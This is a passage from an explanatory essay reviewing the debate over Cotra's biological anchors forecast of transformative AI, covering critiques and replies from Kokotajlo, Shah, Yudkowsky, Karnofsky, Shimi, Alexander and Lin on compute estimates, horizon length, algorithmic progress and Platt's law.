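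Shah criticized Neuromorph, the project Kokotajlo thought least likely to work, though still more likely than not. Shah calculated that running the same search on the 302-neuron brain of the worm *C. elegans* for a simulated day, with 100 generations of 100 brains, would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost about $3. He asked why, if the method works, nobody has produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo answered that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because a worm's genes can specify each of its few neurons individually, while the human genome is far too small to do that for a human brain. Shah replied that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. He expected Neuromorph to fail because nobody knows how to connect the neurons to one another or to their inputs, and searching all the possibilities would exhaust the compute budget. His general reason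 for doubting that twelve orders of magnitude of extra compute would be enough came from Cotra's report, which says that engineers seldom match what evolution has designed and that the brain is expensive to match.

Another commenter found an error in the budget for Amp(GPT-7). Kokotajlo had counted each call to the model as if it processed a single token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. His breeding programme would need about 5 × 10^37 FLOP at a more realistic thousand tokens per call, even after correcting a second error that had made his estimate too high. That is 500 times what the fairy provides. The project could still work with a much smaller programme, but his figures for it are imprecise.

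Shimi, Collman and Perret also reviewed the post separately, and a reader reviewed it at length in the comments. The commenter liked that Kokotajlo started with an amount of computation and asked what could be done with it. People normally imagine a technology and ask how much computation it needs, which assumes that building it would be a sensible use of that much computation. Starting from the computation exposes better uses. But the commenter complained that the examples relied on numbers that merely sound large. Fifty thousand generations of selection may be plenty or far too few, and nothing in the post connects the number to a level of ability. Kokotajlo replied that he made the connection by extending measured trends in existing models. He had left that argument out to save space and because he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI.

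The same unease had led Kokotajlo to write about twelve extra orders of magnitude rather than six, which weakens the post as an argument for early dates. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski noted in the comments that twelve would take about 75 years at the historical rate of one order of magnitude every six or seven years. Kokotajlo said his question was only about how much computation TAI needs, and that falling prices and rising budgets would determine how soon anyone could have that much. He was confident that TAI would arrive by 2030 if six more orders of magnitude were enough with 2020's ideas, and he thought the same was probably true for eight. The near-term forecast therefore depends on how much probability lies within the first six or eight orders of magnitude. A reader could agree with his 90% and still think most of it lies between eight and twelve.

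### Does a month-long task need month-long training examples?

Much of the difference between Kokotajlo's estimate and Cotra's comes from horizon length. Suppose someone wants a model to do work that takes a person a month, such as designing and running a small research project. If the only useful feedback is whether the project succeeded, one training example lasts a month, or about 2.6 million seconds. With Cotra's central values, a brain-scale model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 examples. Training takes about 6 × 10^30 FLOP if each example lasts a second, but about 2 × 10^37 if each lasts a month, and the month-long examples add up to some fifty trillion years of projects.

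People don't learn to run a project that way, and those who expected short examples to suffice thought a model wouldn't have to either. They expected that it could learn most of what it needs from predicting text, with feedback after every word, and then do the month's work as a series of short steps. In Amp(GPT-7), a design of this kind, one call to the model breaks the job into parts, other calls do the parts, and the system saves notes on what to do next.

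A model could train on a mixture of short and long examples, but even a small share of long ones would account for most of the compute. If one example in a hundred lasts a month and the rest last a second, the average is about seven hours, and training takes about 26,000 times as much compute as with short examples alone. Keeping the increase below a factor of ten would require fewer than four long examples in every million. That would still allow more than two billion month-long projects, which seems a lot of practice for a model that already knows most of what people have written down. The dispute is therefore over how much long practice a model needs after it has learned from short examples, and in 2021 nobody had measured this. Cotra told Filan that studying horizon length directly was the most valuable thing scaling researchers could do for timelines.

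Filan wondered whether horizon length was just another name for noise in the training signal, which researchers had already measured. Cotra said it was not. An image classifier that gets feedback on only one in every hundred guesses has a noisy signal, but the guesses are independent, so it can make thousands of them at once. A robot that makes coffee has to walk to the kitchen, start the coffee, wait for it and pour a cup, in that order, before anyone can judge the result, even though the result may be clear. Trainers can shorten the wait by rewarding each step, if they know which steps are good.

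The distinction mattered because Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as present ones, but not that their horizons would stay the same. In 2015, models learning Atari games had horizons of about seven seconds. By 2020, models playing the strategy games StarCraft and Dota had horizons of five to ten minutes. She expected horizons to keep growing as tasks became harder and more realistic. Shah, who discussed the interview for his newsletter, said he had learned the distinction from it.

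Filan pointed out that long horizons could also make training runs impractically long. A computer performing 10^20 FLOP per second would need more than three hundred years to complete a run of 10^30 FLOP, even if a developer could pay for it. Cotra answered that training often works well with very large batches, so more machines can shorten the run. For example, a model that needs 100 million examples can process 100,000 at a time and take only 1,000 steps in sequence. She expected this to hold for the short and medium horizons, but was unsure about the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

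She also said she would put a lot more weight on the short-horizon anchor if a model learned a puzzle game like *Baba Is You* with much less computation than an hour-long horizon implies. In that game, a good player may spend an hour on a level and gets no score until they solve it.

### The case for the lifetime anchor

Readers who expected TAI soonest often favoured the lifetime anchor. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for giving it more weight in a September 2021 LessWrong post about brain-inspired AI. The anchor suits such projects because a baby acquires an adult's knowledge in a few decades, using about 10^24 FLOP by Cotra's count. If researchers could write down the baby's method of learning, the system would learn the contents of an adult mind, so they would not have to search for them.

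Cotra had heard versions of this argument and remained sceptical. Every model she knew of took longer than a person to learn a given task, and the lifetime anchor would require that to change sharply in a short time. Some people had told her that a good curriculum would let a model pick up the basics quickly and then teach itself more efficiently than standard training. She gave their judgement a little weight but did not share it.

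Filan asked whether psychology could help in choosing between the lifetime and evolution anchors, since the choice resembles the old argument over how much of the mind is innate. Cotra had deliberately stayed out of that literature, which she expected to be a mess, and she doubted that it would settle the matter. Even if people learn nearly everything they know, they may learn it with an unusually efficient method that evolution took a very long time to find. Reproducing that method would still take a lot of computation.

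Her other reason was the economic argument behind her cut to the low estimates, that somebody would already have trained a transformative model if it were cheap. The discount was heaviest at a training cost of $1 million and shrank steadily to nothing at $30 billion, where she thought the lack of a model was not evidence. People with short timelines complained that she had too much faith in markets and had nearly ruled out their view in advance. She accepted that she "sort of" had. She thought her forecast would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten, without this assumption and a related one that useful products would appear before TAI.

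Neither side could express the brain-inspired argument very well in the model. The argument's main uncertainty is when, if ever, scientists will work out how the brain learns, which could happen in any decade, but Cotra's anchor weights do not change over time. She told Filan that one could give the lifetime anchor a 5% chance of working in 2020 and 50% by 2080. She had not done so because she would have had to make up the values in between and did not think breakthroughs were an important factor. Someone who thinks they are can only raise the fixed weight, which makes early dates much more likely. On Cotra's trends for prices and spending, the largest affordable training run in 2035 is about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, twenty times the lifetime anchor's adjusted median, so more than half of any weight moved to this anchor becomes probability of TAI by 2035.

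### Which inputs did Cotra trust least?

Cotra told Filan that the brain's computation mattered most to the forecast, followed by horizon length, but she thought the least was known about algorithmic progress. Apart from the study of computer vision described earlier, she had relied on one older report, by the AI forecasting researcher Katja Grace, which covered six areas such as game playing and factoring. She said she had "basically nothing to go on" for the limits on how far algorithms could improve under each anchor, and had made those numbers up. When Filan asked her to set algorithmic progress to zero, the chance of TAI fell from about 20% to 12% by 2036 and from about 80% to 60% by 2100.

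She had also guessed the limit on how cheap hardware could get. The price of computation had fallen by twelve orders of magnitude in 75 years, and she assumed it would fall by six more over the next 80. None of these limits took effect until after 2060, later than her median, so they mattered less than they might seem to.

Some critics of Cotra's spending forecast found a training run of nearly a trillion dollars absurd, while others said it would be rational to spend far more on transformative AI (TAI). In the spreadsheet, raising the starting budget from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the chance of TAI within five years from 3% to 10%. Assuming that spending doubled every year raised the chance of TAI by 2036 from 20% to 25%. Cotra thought a better forecast would account for how much companies could borrow and how much of the profit from TAI they could keep.

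She set aside 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low. Unlike the written report, the version she described to Filan reduced this to 3% by 2100 and moved the difference to the six anchors. Keeping it at 10% would have lowered her figure for 2100 from about 80% to 70%.

Filan's hardest question was whether the forecast depended on when it was made. Cotra agreed that somebody could have made nearly the same estimate in 1960, from a rough count of the brain's synapses and the theory of how many examples a model needs. They might have chosen the same compute requirement for 1960 methods, then expected sixty years of better algorithms to reduce it by one to three orders of magnitude. Cotra applied the unreduced figure to 2020 methods. She had tried to allow for this by comparing current technology with its natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes, and by making her distribution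 wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would hardly change the result.

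## Can biological quantities tell us when AI will arrive?

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". The essay is an invented conversation in which a character called Eliezer argues with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, "Somebody on the Internet" in 2006 and "OpenPhil" in 2020. The OpenPhil character's lines are only Yudkowsky's guesses about how the foundation would answer. The characters discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason about as generally as a person, rather than TAI, but neither side put much emphasis on the difference.

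Karnofsky answered on 23 December 2021 with *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. About half of it is quotations, because he thought critics, including Yudkowsky, often misdescribed what they criticized. He thought most of Yudkowsky's essay attacked assumptions that Cotra had never made.

### One graph and two unknowns

Yudkowsky listed three things that determine when AGI arrives. One is the computing power available, which has grown steadily enough to graph. Another is how much researchers know about building minds. The last is how much computing power AGI would take at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AGI becomes possible in the first year t for which

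A(t) ≥ R(k(t))

Here A is the computation available, k is the state of knowledge, and R is the computation AGI requires given that knowledge. A rises over time and R falls, so A eventually reaches R. Yudkowsky could therefore predict that AGI would arrive eventually, but not when, because nobody can plot k or R. He compared the problem to his joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could get a date from it without knowing the IQ needed today.

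Cotra's model supplies the missing function. Leaving aside her limits on how far algorithms can improve, it amounts to

R(t) = R₂₀₂₀ × 2^(−(t − 2020)/h)

where R₂₀₂₀ is the compute requirement with 2020 methods and h is the two to three years that better algorithms take to halve it. Yudkowsky rejected both parts. He thought that biology could not supply R₂₀₂₀, and that new knowledge replaces one method with another instead of making the same method steadily cheaper.

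### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thought that forecasting AGI from the brain's computation was like predicting that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, roughly the power the brain uses. People see at once that the energy comparison is useless because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how a brain uses computation, and nothing about how the first AGI will use it. Yudkowsky expected that anyone who learned the details would find just as large a difference between how the two use computation.

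Karnofsky responded that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as machines used more power for computing. Machines would also need to have shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and to be starting to recognize images and speech as their consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. Finally, there would have to be no better measure. He thought computation met these conditions but power did not.

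This is a good answer to the charge that computation is irrelevant, but Cotra also needs to link human-level AI to the amount of computation in a human brain. AI may improve reliably with more computation even if human-level AI needs nothing like that amount. The link depends on loose comparisons, like the one with insects. Cotra had judged AlphaStar, which ran on about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, to be about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten essay of February 2022, had no idea what this meant and asked whether the two were supposed to be equally good at online games or at stinging people.

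Yudkowsky drew one confident conclusion from biology, that a mind as capable as ours could run on fewer operations per second than the brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does at the speed of perception must take no more than about a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by running an enormous number of steps in parallel. A fast processor can run parallel steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine cannot in general run sequential steps all at once, so a chip should need few operations for some work that takes a brain many. He added that the brain's computation takes about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. One reader disputed his picture of wasteful biology, pointing out that cells copy DNA at close to the thermodynamic limit. Another answered that a brain that saves energy by running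 slowly may still waste operations.

Karnofsky understood Yudkowsky to expect software well over a hundred times as efficient as the brain's, and would not bet on an AGI built in the coming decades being that efficient. The two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky was describing what is possible in principle. He said himself that this can't be used to predict a date, since it doesn't show when anyone will know enough to build such software.

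### Two paths of search

"Somebody on the Internet" instead adds up all the computation that brains performed over evolution. He gets 10^43 operations, a hundred times Cotra's figure, and concludes that AGI is a long way off. Yudkowsky recalled dismissing such a number as ridiculously large at the time. He had not foreseen that researchers would come to rely on gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its parameters in small steps that reduce its errors. But repeating evolution appealed to people mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind, so he expected almost anything researchers learned to give them a method that needed less computation.

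Karnofsky accepted that 10^43 could be challenged as a median, but found it hard to see how it could be irrelevant. He thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so evolution's total computation was a rough upper limit.

Adam Shimi, who had recently written a post interpreting Yudkowsky's arguments, thought this reply missed the central point. He described evolution and human research as two paths through a space of possible designs. Unlike evolution, researchers can have an insight and build on it, and the two paths may not lead to the same part of the space. Shimi therefore thought that Cotra's defenders had to show that the paths were connected before using the length of one to estimate the length of the other. He agreed that simulating all of evolution would produce AGI, but nobody knows how detailed the simulation would need to be, and it would take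 so much computation that he thought it had no bearing on timelines.

Another commenter argued that the burden of proof was on Yudkowsky, because researchers can study what evolution made. The commenter said deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain, so AI development follows evolution's path to some extent. Shimi replied that copying a brain is still a very different process from evolving one.

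Karnofsky answered that evolution played a minor part in the report, mostly as an upper bound, and that even this anchor implied about a 50% chance of TAI this century. He did not think a difference between two processes refuted the guess that the second would need no more computation than the first. He acknowledged that this involved a lot of guesswork and that a reader had to share some of his intuitions.

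Shimi was right about using biological quantities to estimate a median date, and Karnofsky was right about using them as a ceiling. If the total computation evolution used is only a ceiling, AI research need not follow a path connected to evolution's, as long as researchers search no worse than evolution did. But Cotra gave evolution only 10% of the weight. The middle of her distribution comes from brain-sized neural networks, and treating the computation needed to train them as a ceiling assumes that such a network would work if trained roughly as she describes.

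In a parallel exchange under Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo suggested keeping Cotra's framework and discarding the anchors. He entered his own distribution over the compute requirement, using biology as one source of evidence among others. Shimi thought this did not solve the problem, because anyone who really knew how computation turns into AGI would know how to build it and so would be very close to having it. Kokotajlo still wanted a distribution, because people have to make decisions such as whether to go to graduate school.

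### What happens when the method changes?

When Moravec wrote in 1988, a chess program searched through possible moves and needed hardly any training. In 2007 the winning submission for the Netflix Prize, a machine-learning contest, averaged the outputs of 107 models, because nobody had a standard way to turn much more computation into better results. Deep learning provided one, but it needed enormous training runs. Moravec left out the computation needed for training because AI did not yet depend on it. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's model was likewise tied to the AI methods of its time, and that three decades were enough for several more changes of this kind. He expected the makers of AGI to use a method she had not thought of, rather than train her 300-trillion-parameter network with faster algorithms, and that method might not involve the quantities in her model at all.

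The OpenPhil character objects that the model already covers this, since it assumes steady algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky tested that assumption by applying it to past systems, and he did not believe the results. He thought it implied that 2006 methods could have reached professional level at Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of DeepMind's AlphaGo, and that methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation.

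Cotra replied in the comments that her definition was more generous than this. To find the requirement for a given year, she imagines a team of good researchers, about as large as AlphaGo's, with as much money as it could use and two to five years to work, during which it can invent new methods. She thought such a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she was not sure of the ratios. She found the definition convoluted but had not come up with a better one in ten hours of thought. The definition weakens Yudkowsky's test, but it also makes the assumption very hard to check, because nobody can observe what such a team would have achieved in 2006.

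The most popular comment, by Carl Shulman, an independent researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, defended the focus on hardware. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the labour going into AI had grown by only a few, and that better algorithms often came from having more hardware to experiment with. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether a 1960s chatbot like Eliza could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm improves with more computation until it levels off. He added that new algorithms mostly raise the level at which this happens, and that researchers tend to find them once the hardware is available. Kosoy thought this might justify using biology as an upper bound, but she still saw no reason why performance should follow one smooth curve across a series of very different algorithms, as the neural-network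 anchors require.

Paul Christiano tried to measure how much hardware and software each contributed to progress in chess. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. With modern algorithms, a team could have won it using about a fiftieth as much computation. With modern hardware, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost. Hardware therefore contributed more if the goal is to match the 1995 champion. Software matters much more if the goal is to match the best programs of 2015, because the old algorithms basically cannot reach that level on any hardware. This second comparison is closer to Cotra's problem, since she asks what the methods of 2020 could do at a level no machine had reached.

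Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky had misread the report on this point. Cotra says that TAI may come from a completely different kind of AI, and she treats each anchor as standing for a wide range of unknown routes of similar difficulty. Karnofsky therefore read her estimates as bounds on the date. After weighing easier routes against possible delays, Cotra treated the results as central estimates, though she admitted she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations". Karnofsky also doubted that a new approach would dominate AI by 2040. Deep learning had led the field for almost a decade, and he suspected that earlier methods had changed more often because they were achieving less.

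The effect of a new training method on the forecast depends on how much compute it saves. In Cotra's projections, affordable training runs, adjusted for better algorithms, grow tenfold every three or four years around the middle of the century. A discovery that cut the compute needed for training by a factor of a thousand would therefore bring her median forward by about a decade, which is well within the range of medians she thought plausible. Yudkowsky had larger changes in mind. He put the gain from replacing evolutionary search with gradient descent at ten orders of magnitude. Another gain of that size would make the model's date meaningless, because it would reduce her median requirement to about 10^25 FLOP, less than she expected a single training run to use in 2025.

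However, Yudkowsky could not show that the next change in AI methods would save computation. The last one, deep learning, needed far more than Moravec had allowed for. The OpenPhil character points out that an estimate cannot be both uninformative and predictably too late, and Yudkowsky conceded that this was partly fair. He replied that the biological estimate gave very little information about dates, and that he based his view that Open Philanthropy's dates were too late on his own model, which he did not set out.

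For readers who insisted on using biological quantities, he suggested imagining a scale from the computation used by evolution down to that used by a single brain. In 1960 researchers knew so little that repeating evolution might have been the route to AI that took the least computation. Gradient descent had moved them a long way down the scale, and further discoveries would move them further. He called this a clever argument for people who were making mistakes he could not fully correct.

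A commenter called greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, raised a problem that Yudkowsky had not. Computation might not be the main obstacle, because a model also needs data or practice environments that contain the skill it is meant to learn. Text happened to be plentiful, but nobody knew what data would teach general intelligence or had a good way to measure progress towards it. Kokotajlo thought money could solve this. A company that spent $10 billion on a training run could add 10% to its budget and pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to prepare data. Greghb answered that people think so because they have mostly worked on problems where data is easy to get. Karnofsky found the objection stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on, but he kept his dates because he expected developers to turn to data once computation was plentiful, and because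 several decades is a long time.

### Were the earlier forecasts so bad?

Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. They reached that speed in 2008, but no human-level AI appeared. Yudkowsky presented this as the original failure that later forecasters repeated with different biological quantities. He counted himself among them because he had written as a teenager in 1999 that the most realistic date was 2020.

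Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. Moravec's 1988 book gives 2010 as the date for a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain, and 2030 as the date by which a $1,000 personal computer would have the same power. One section is titled "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. If 2028 was the forecast, it had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote.

Karnofsky defended even the earlier date. He expected TAI around 2060, but still thought a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive next to the usual view that AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. The forecast would look even better if AI came between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect. Another commenter similarly objected to the essay's title, arguing that anyone who says a trick never works should compare it with another way of forecasting, and that biological forecasts had done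 fairly well against the alternatives.

Yudkowsky's other historical argument was Platt's law, which he credits to Charles Platt and which says that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report arrived at 2050, and Yudkowsky joked that the adjustable numbers in her model were there to produce that result. The other forecasts he mentions fit the law less well than hers does.

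| Forecaster | Year made | Year forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as Yudkowsky reads him | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Moravec, as his defenders read him | 1988 | 2028 | 40 |
| Vernor Vinge, science-fiction writer | 1993 | by 2023 | 30 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |

Before Cotra, only Vinge gave thirty years, and Yudkowsky suspected that he had chosen the number as a reference to Platt.

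Matthew Barnett checked the law against a larger collection of forecasts from AI Impacts, a research group. He first thought it held up well enough for a half-joking claim. Karnofsky disagreed, and when Barnett fitted a line to the data, it implied that a forecast made in 2020 should put AI more than thirty years away. Dropping every prediction later than 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, improved the fit and gave a median of 25 years. Alexander pointed out that the average forecast has to be some number of years away, so an average near thirty does not by itself discredit the forecasts. Alexander also tried a weaker version of the law, in which the predicted date moves back about a year every year. That seemed roughly true from 1960 to the present, but not obviously so since 1980.

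Shimi thought discussing the law was a distraction, since Yudkowsky mentions it only briefly and none of his other arguments depends on it. Karnofsky replied to a milder version of the argument, that forecasts are suspicious if they keep landing a few decades away. By his own dates, and even more by Yudkowsky's, "a few decades" had been a good answer for some time. The answer was therefore not foolish, but a fixed answer can be nearly right for years without containing any information. If AGI arrives in 2035, "thirty years from now" was thirty years too early in 1975, right in 2005 and fifteen years too late in 2020.

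Cotra could best answer the suspicion by showing that her date depends on her evidence. Alexander, who was nervous that so many methods gave dates near 2050, changed half a dozen inputs in her spreadsheet. For example, he gave the lifetime anchor more weight, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of hers, and assumed that algorithms would improve faster and hardware more slowly. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This is weak evidence that the date is robust, because his changes partly cancelled one another, but it suggests that 2050 did not come from one conveniently chosen number.

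### Does doubt make the date later?

One character in the essay, Humbali, keeps asking Yudkowsky what happens if he is wrong. Yudkowsky puts more probability on the years before 2050 than Open Philanthropy does, so his distribution is less spread out (it has lower entropy). Humbali argues that if Yudkowsky doubts himself at all, he should spread it out more, and that this would move his median later, towards Open Philanthropy's.

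Yudkowsky replied with a distribution whose median is 50,000 years away. It has far more entropy than either of theirs. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, the chance that it arrives within the next thousand years is

1 − 2^(−1,000/50,000) ≈ 1.4%

Someone who holds this view is nearly 99% sure that AGI will not arrive for a millennium, which even Humbali finds overconfident. Spreading a probability distribution further into the future means being more confident that AGI will not arrive soon, so a later forecast is not humbler by default.

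Readers found other faults in Humbali's reasoning. A forecaster's distribution should already include the chance that he is wrong, so being reminded of that chance gives him no reason to change it. If he does lose faith in his model, he should go back to what he believed before he had it, which could mean an earlier or a later date. One reader noted that moving some of Cotra's probability from around 2050 to the next few years would raise the entropy of her distribution and make its median earlier.

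Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy did not argue like Humbali. He had in mind an effective altruist he had met, who could not understand why Yudkowsky was not moving his estimate towards the foundation's. Karnofsky sided with Yudkowsky, writing that the report gives people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology no reason to change their minds. His own case against early dates was mostly that he had not seen strong arguments for them, and that the burden of proof was on the people who expected them.

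Karnofsky acknowledged that this burden of proof had made his median later than the report alone would have. This put him closer to Humbali's position than he seems to have noticed. A late default needs as much support as an early one, unless he had evidence that AI tends to arrive later than models predict. A commenter also raised a practical objection. Even if forecasters should place the burden of proof on early dates, the commenter argued, people deciding what to do should place it on the case for waiting, because preparations for early AI still help if AI comes late.

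Yudkowsky also thought that the report's caution made it more misleading. In his view, its length, many alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty would impress readers and make them trust the final number more, when the uncertainty was a reason to reject that number. Karnofsky objected to the portrayal of a foundation promoting a grand report, since the report was still a draft in Google Docs over a year after its release.

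### How far did it move Scott Alexander?

Alexander read both sides as an outsider who did not feel qualified to judge them. He was most persuaded by Yudkowsky's arguments that forecasters should not use biological anchors at all and that sudden changes of method are more realistic than smooth progress. But he thought these arguments mostly made the forecast less certain without making it earlier. Moravec's date had been too early, so if Cotra was repeating his mistake, the precedent suggested that AI would come later than she thought.

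Alexander made the case against biological anchors with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist assumes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. In 1858 the *Great Eastern* was about 200 metres long. Alexander gave the Moon a diameter of 350 kilometres, a tenth of the real figure, and assumed that ships double in length every 18 years. Ships would then need to grow 1,750-fold, or 10.8 doublings, which gives a date of 2052. He noted that it was easy and fun to adjust the numbers until they gave Cotra's year.

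He did not think the parody was fatal. Making a ship longer doesn't get it into space, but computation can substitute for knowledge. Somebody with no idea how to build a mind could rerun evolution, and somebody with no idea how to play Go could in principle search every possible game. Research reduces the computation these tasks require, and Cotra's model has a term for that. This explains why computation is a better measure than ship length, but it leaves open how fast the required computation will fall, which was Yudkowsky's complaint.

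Alexander found two points most persuasive in the report's favour. The first was a table by Christiano that compares natural and engineered versions of the same thing. Nature usually did better by some finite amount, often a few orders of magnitude, so Alexander felt he could add the difference to the error bars and proceed. He admitted that the estimates ranged over five orders of magnitude and that some were changing quickly, such as the one for solar power. The second point was Shulman's argument that new methods tend to appear once the hardware for them exists.

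He wrote of the report, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it," but it hardly changed his view. His earlier view came mainly from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users then expected AGI in the 2040s or early 2050s, and from a survey of AI researchers that gave a date in the 2060s. Cotra's date fell between the two.

Yudkowsky's essay did not shift Alexander's view any further. Yudkowsky refused to name a year because he thought this would make his judgement worse and might harm other people's mental health. He said only that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. Alexander described this as a black box with "EARLY" written on it. He could not see what he would do differently if he believed it, since funders were already eager to support good safety research, whether it would produce results in five years or thirty.

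### What could settle it?

Karnofsky thought that something close to GPT, with enough computation and a few decades of further work, would probably be enough for transformative AI. If so, it is useful to know what that would cost, even if nobody ever spends that much. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4, however large anyone made it. This was one of his few predictions that people could test within a few years. Language models have since gone well past GPT-4, which counts against him. However, developers have changed their training methods as well as their budgets, and nobody has trained a network as large as the one he was discussing. In 2026, Alexander thought that the report's challengers had mostly turned out to be wrong about its assumptions.

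Researchers could also measure how much methods matter by running old ones with modern amounts of computation. If a network design from before 2017 came close to a recent language model when given a few times as much computation, Cotra's assumption that the computation required halves smoothly over time would look reasonable. If its performance levelled off far below the recent model's, as the program Fritz's does in chess compared with newer engines, Yudkowsky's account of progress would look better.

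The amount of computation the first transformative AI uses may do little to settle the debate, because Cotra's distribution is so wide that nearly any figure would fall inside it. How the system was built will be better evidence. A very large neural network trained at great expense would fit her model, while a cheap system of an unfamiliar kind would fit Yudkowsky's argument.

Platt's law is easier to check, because it predicts that Cotra's date will keep moving later. But by August 2022 she had moved her median earlier, to 2040, which was only eighteen years away.

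Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would have good information about when AGI would arrive until about two years beforehand, and perhaps not even then. He thought that a model good enough to produce a date like 2050 should also produce bold predictions about the next few years. His OpenPhil character replies that a forecast as wide as Cotra's does not claim to time AI's arrival precisely, and so should not have to produce such predictions. But her model does include near-term predictions about the price of computation, the size of training budgets and the pace of algorithmic progress, and people could check all of them long before TAI arrived.

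## Would that much computation be enough?

Cotra could have been right about prices, budgets and algorithms but wrong about when TAI would arrive. A developer who can afford 10^34 FLOP must also turn that computation into a working system, and may lack the training data, a suitable network design, or an idea that nobody has had yet. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the report he had heard, including this one, and explained why he relied on the report anyway.

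### Limits on the date

Karnofsky did not expect anyone to build TAI the way the model assumes, by training one enormous network by trial and error on very long tasks. He guessed that narrow systems would prove useful first, as translation and search already had. Their success would attract money, produce data on how people work with AI, and show developers what was holding the systems back. The systems would take on broader work until some combination of them could automate enough of science and technology to be transformative.

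He also thought computation was probably not the only major obstacle. Developers have to give a system a huge number of attempts at the task they care about, which might be prohibitively hard for something like scientific research. But an idea from neuroscience might make such training unnecessary. Cotra's forecast models neither possibility. Kokotajlo had praised the report by comparing it to a climate model, but Karnofsky argued that a climate model includes every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, while Cotra's model leaves out already identifiable factors that will almost certainly matter.

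He therefore used the report to judge which probabilities were hard to defend.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Estimates he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

He based his estimate for 2060 on a feeling that he would be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by then. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowered it here because he thought the burden of proof was on people predicting TAI. He would be surprised partly because, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford almost any training run they might want by 2060, even for models ten times the size of a human brain. They would also have had forty years to deal with the other obstacles, about as long as had passed between the Apple IIe and his essay. By 2100 they could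 afford as many computations as all animals in history had performed, and would have had longer to deal with those obstacles than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote.

Both late limits depend on the high anchors being enough computation to produce TAI. If computation is plentiful and TAI still hasn't arrived, that is surprising only to someone who thinks that computation, with some decades of work, would produce it. To a reader who thinks AI needs an unknown idea, Cotra's projections show only that a lack of computation won't delay it. Karnofsky answered that once computation is plentiful, other bottlenecks will attract money and talent. This is reasonable, but the biological quantities contribute little to it, because forty years is a long time for research whether or not anyone has estimated the brain's computation.

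Cotra told Filan that her whole analysis rests on the claim that some amount of computation in the biological range would be enough. In a passage of the report that Ahuja and Schmidt quote, the claim also assumes that researchers have as much training data as they want.

### Lin's doubts about scaling

Lin, who had worked in theoretical physics before joining the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned that claim in her review. She doubted that 2022 architectures would scale, and she argued that evolution could not serve as a fallback because nobody knows how to set up the search.

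Her technical argument about scaling dealt with feedforward networks, the simplest kind, which pass data through their layers once and keep nothing from one input to the next. According to the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. The theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them. Some people nonetheless take it as evidence that deep learning can do anything a brain can, and Lin noted that Cotra's report mentions it.

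For example, a large network has more than enough capacity to add any two numbers of moderate size. But if it has only seen sums below 100 in training, it will not learn to add 99 and 1, because nothing in the training has shown it how to produce a third digit. Drawing on recent theoretical work, Lin described roughly what such networks learn in practice: training sets how much weight each of a vast collection of features gets, and the network adds up the results. She considered this a large advance on earlier machine learning, where engineers had to design the features by hand, but still a limited way to compute.

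A reader on the EA Forum objected that she had left out most of the networks that mattered. Recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step of a sequence to the next, produce far better text than even much larger feedforward networks. The reader also doubted that a method able to use all possible features was much of a constraint.

Lin agreed that she had not shown that other architectures couldn't scale to TAI, and said she had not claimed to. She had wanted to show that the theorem doesn't justify confidence, and to give an example of how someone might prove that an architecture has limits, by first working out a theory of what it learns. On the constraint, she replied that weighing features leaves out other kinds of computation, such as those that use memory.

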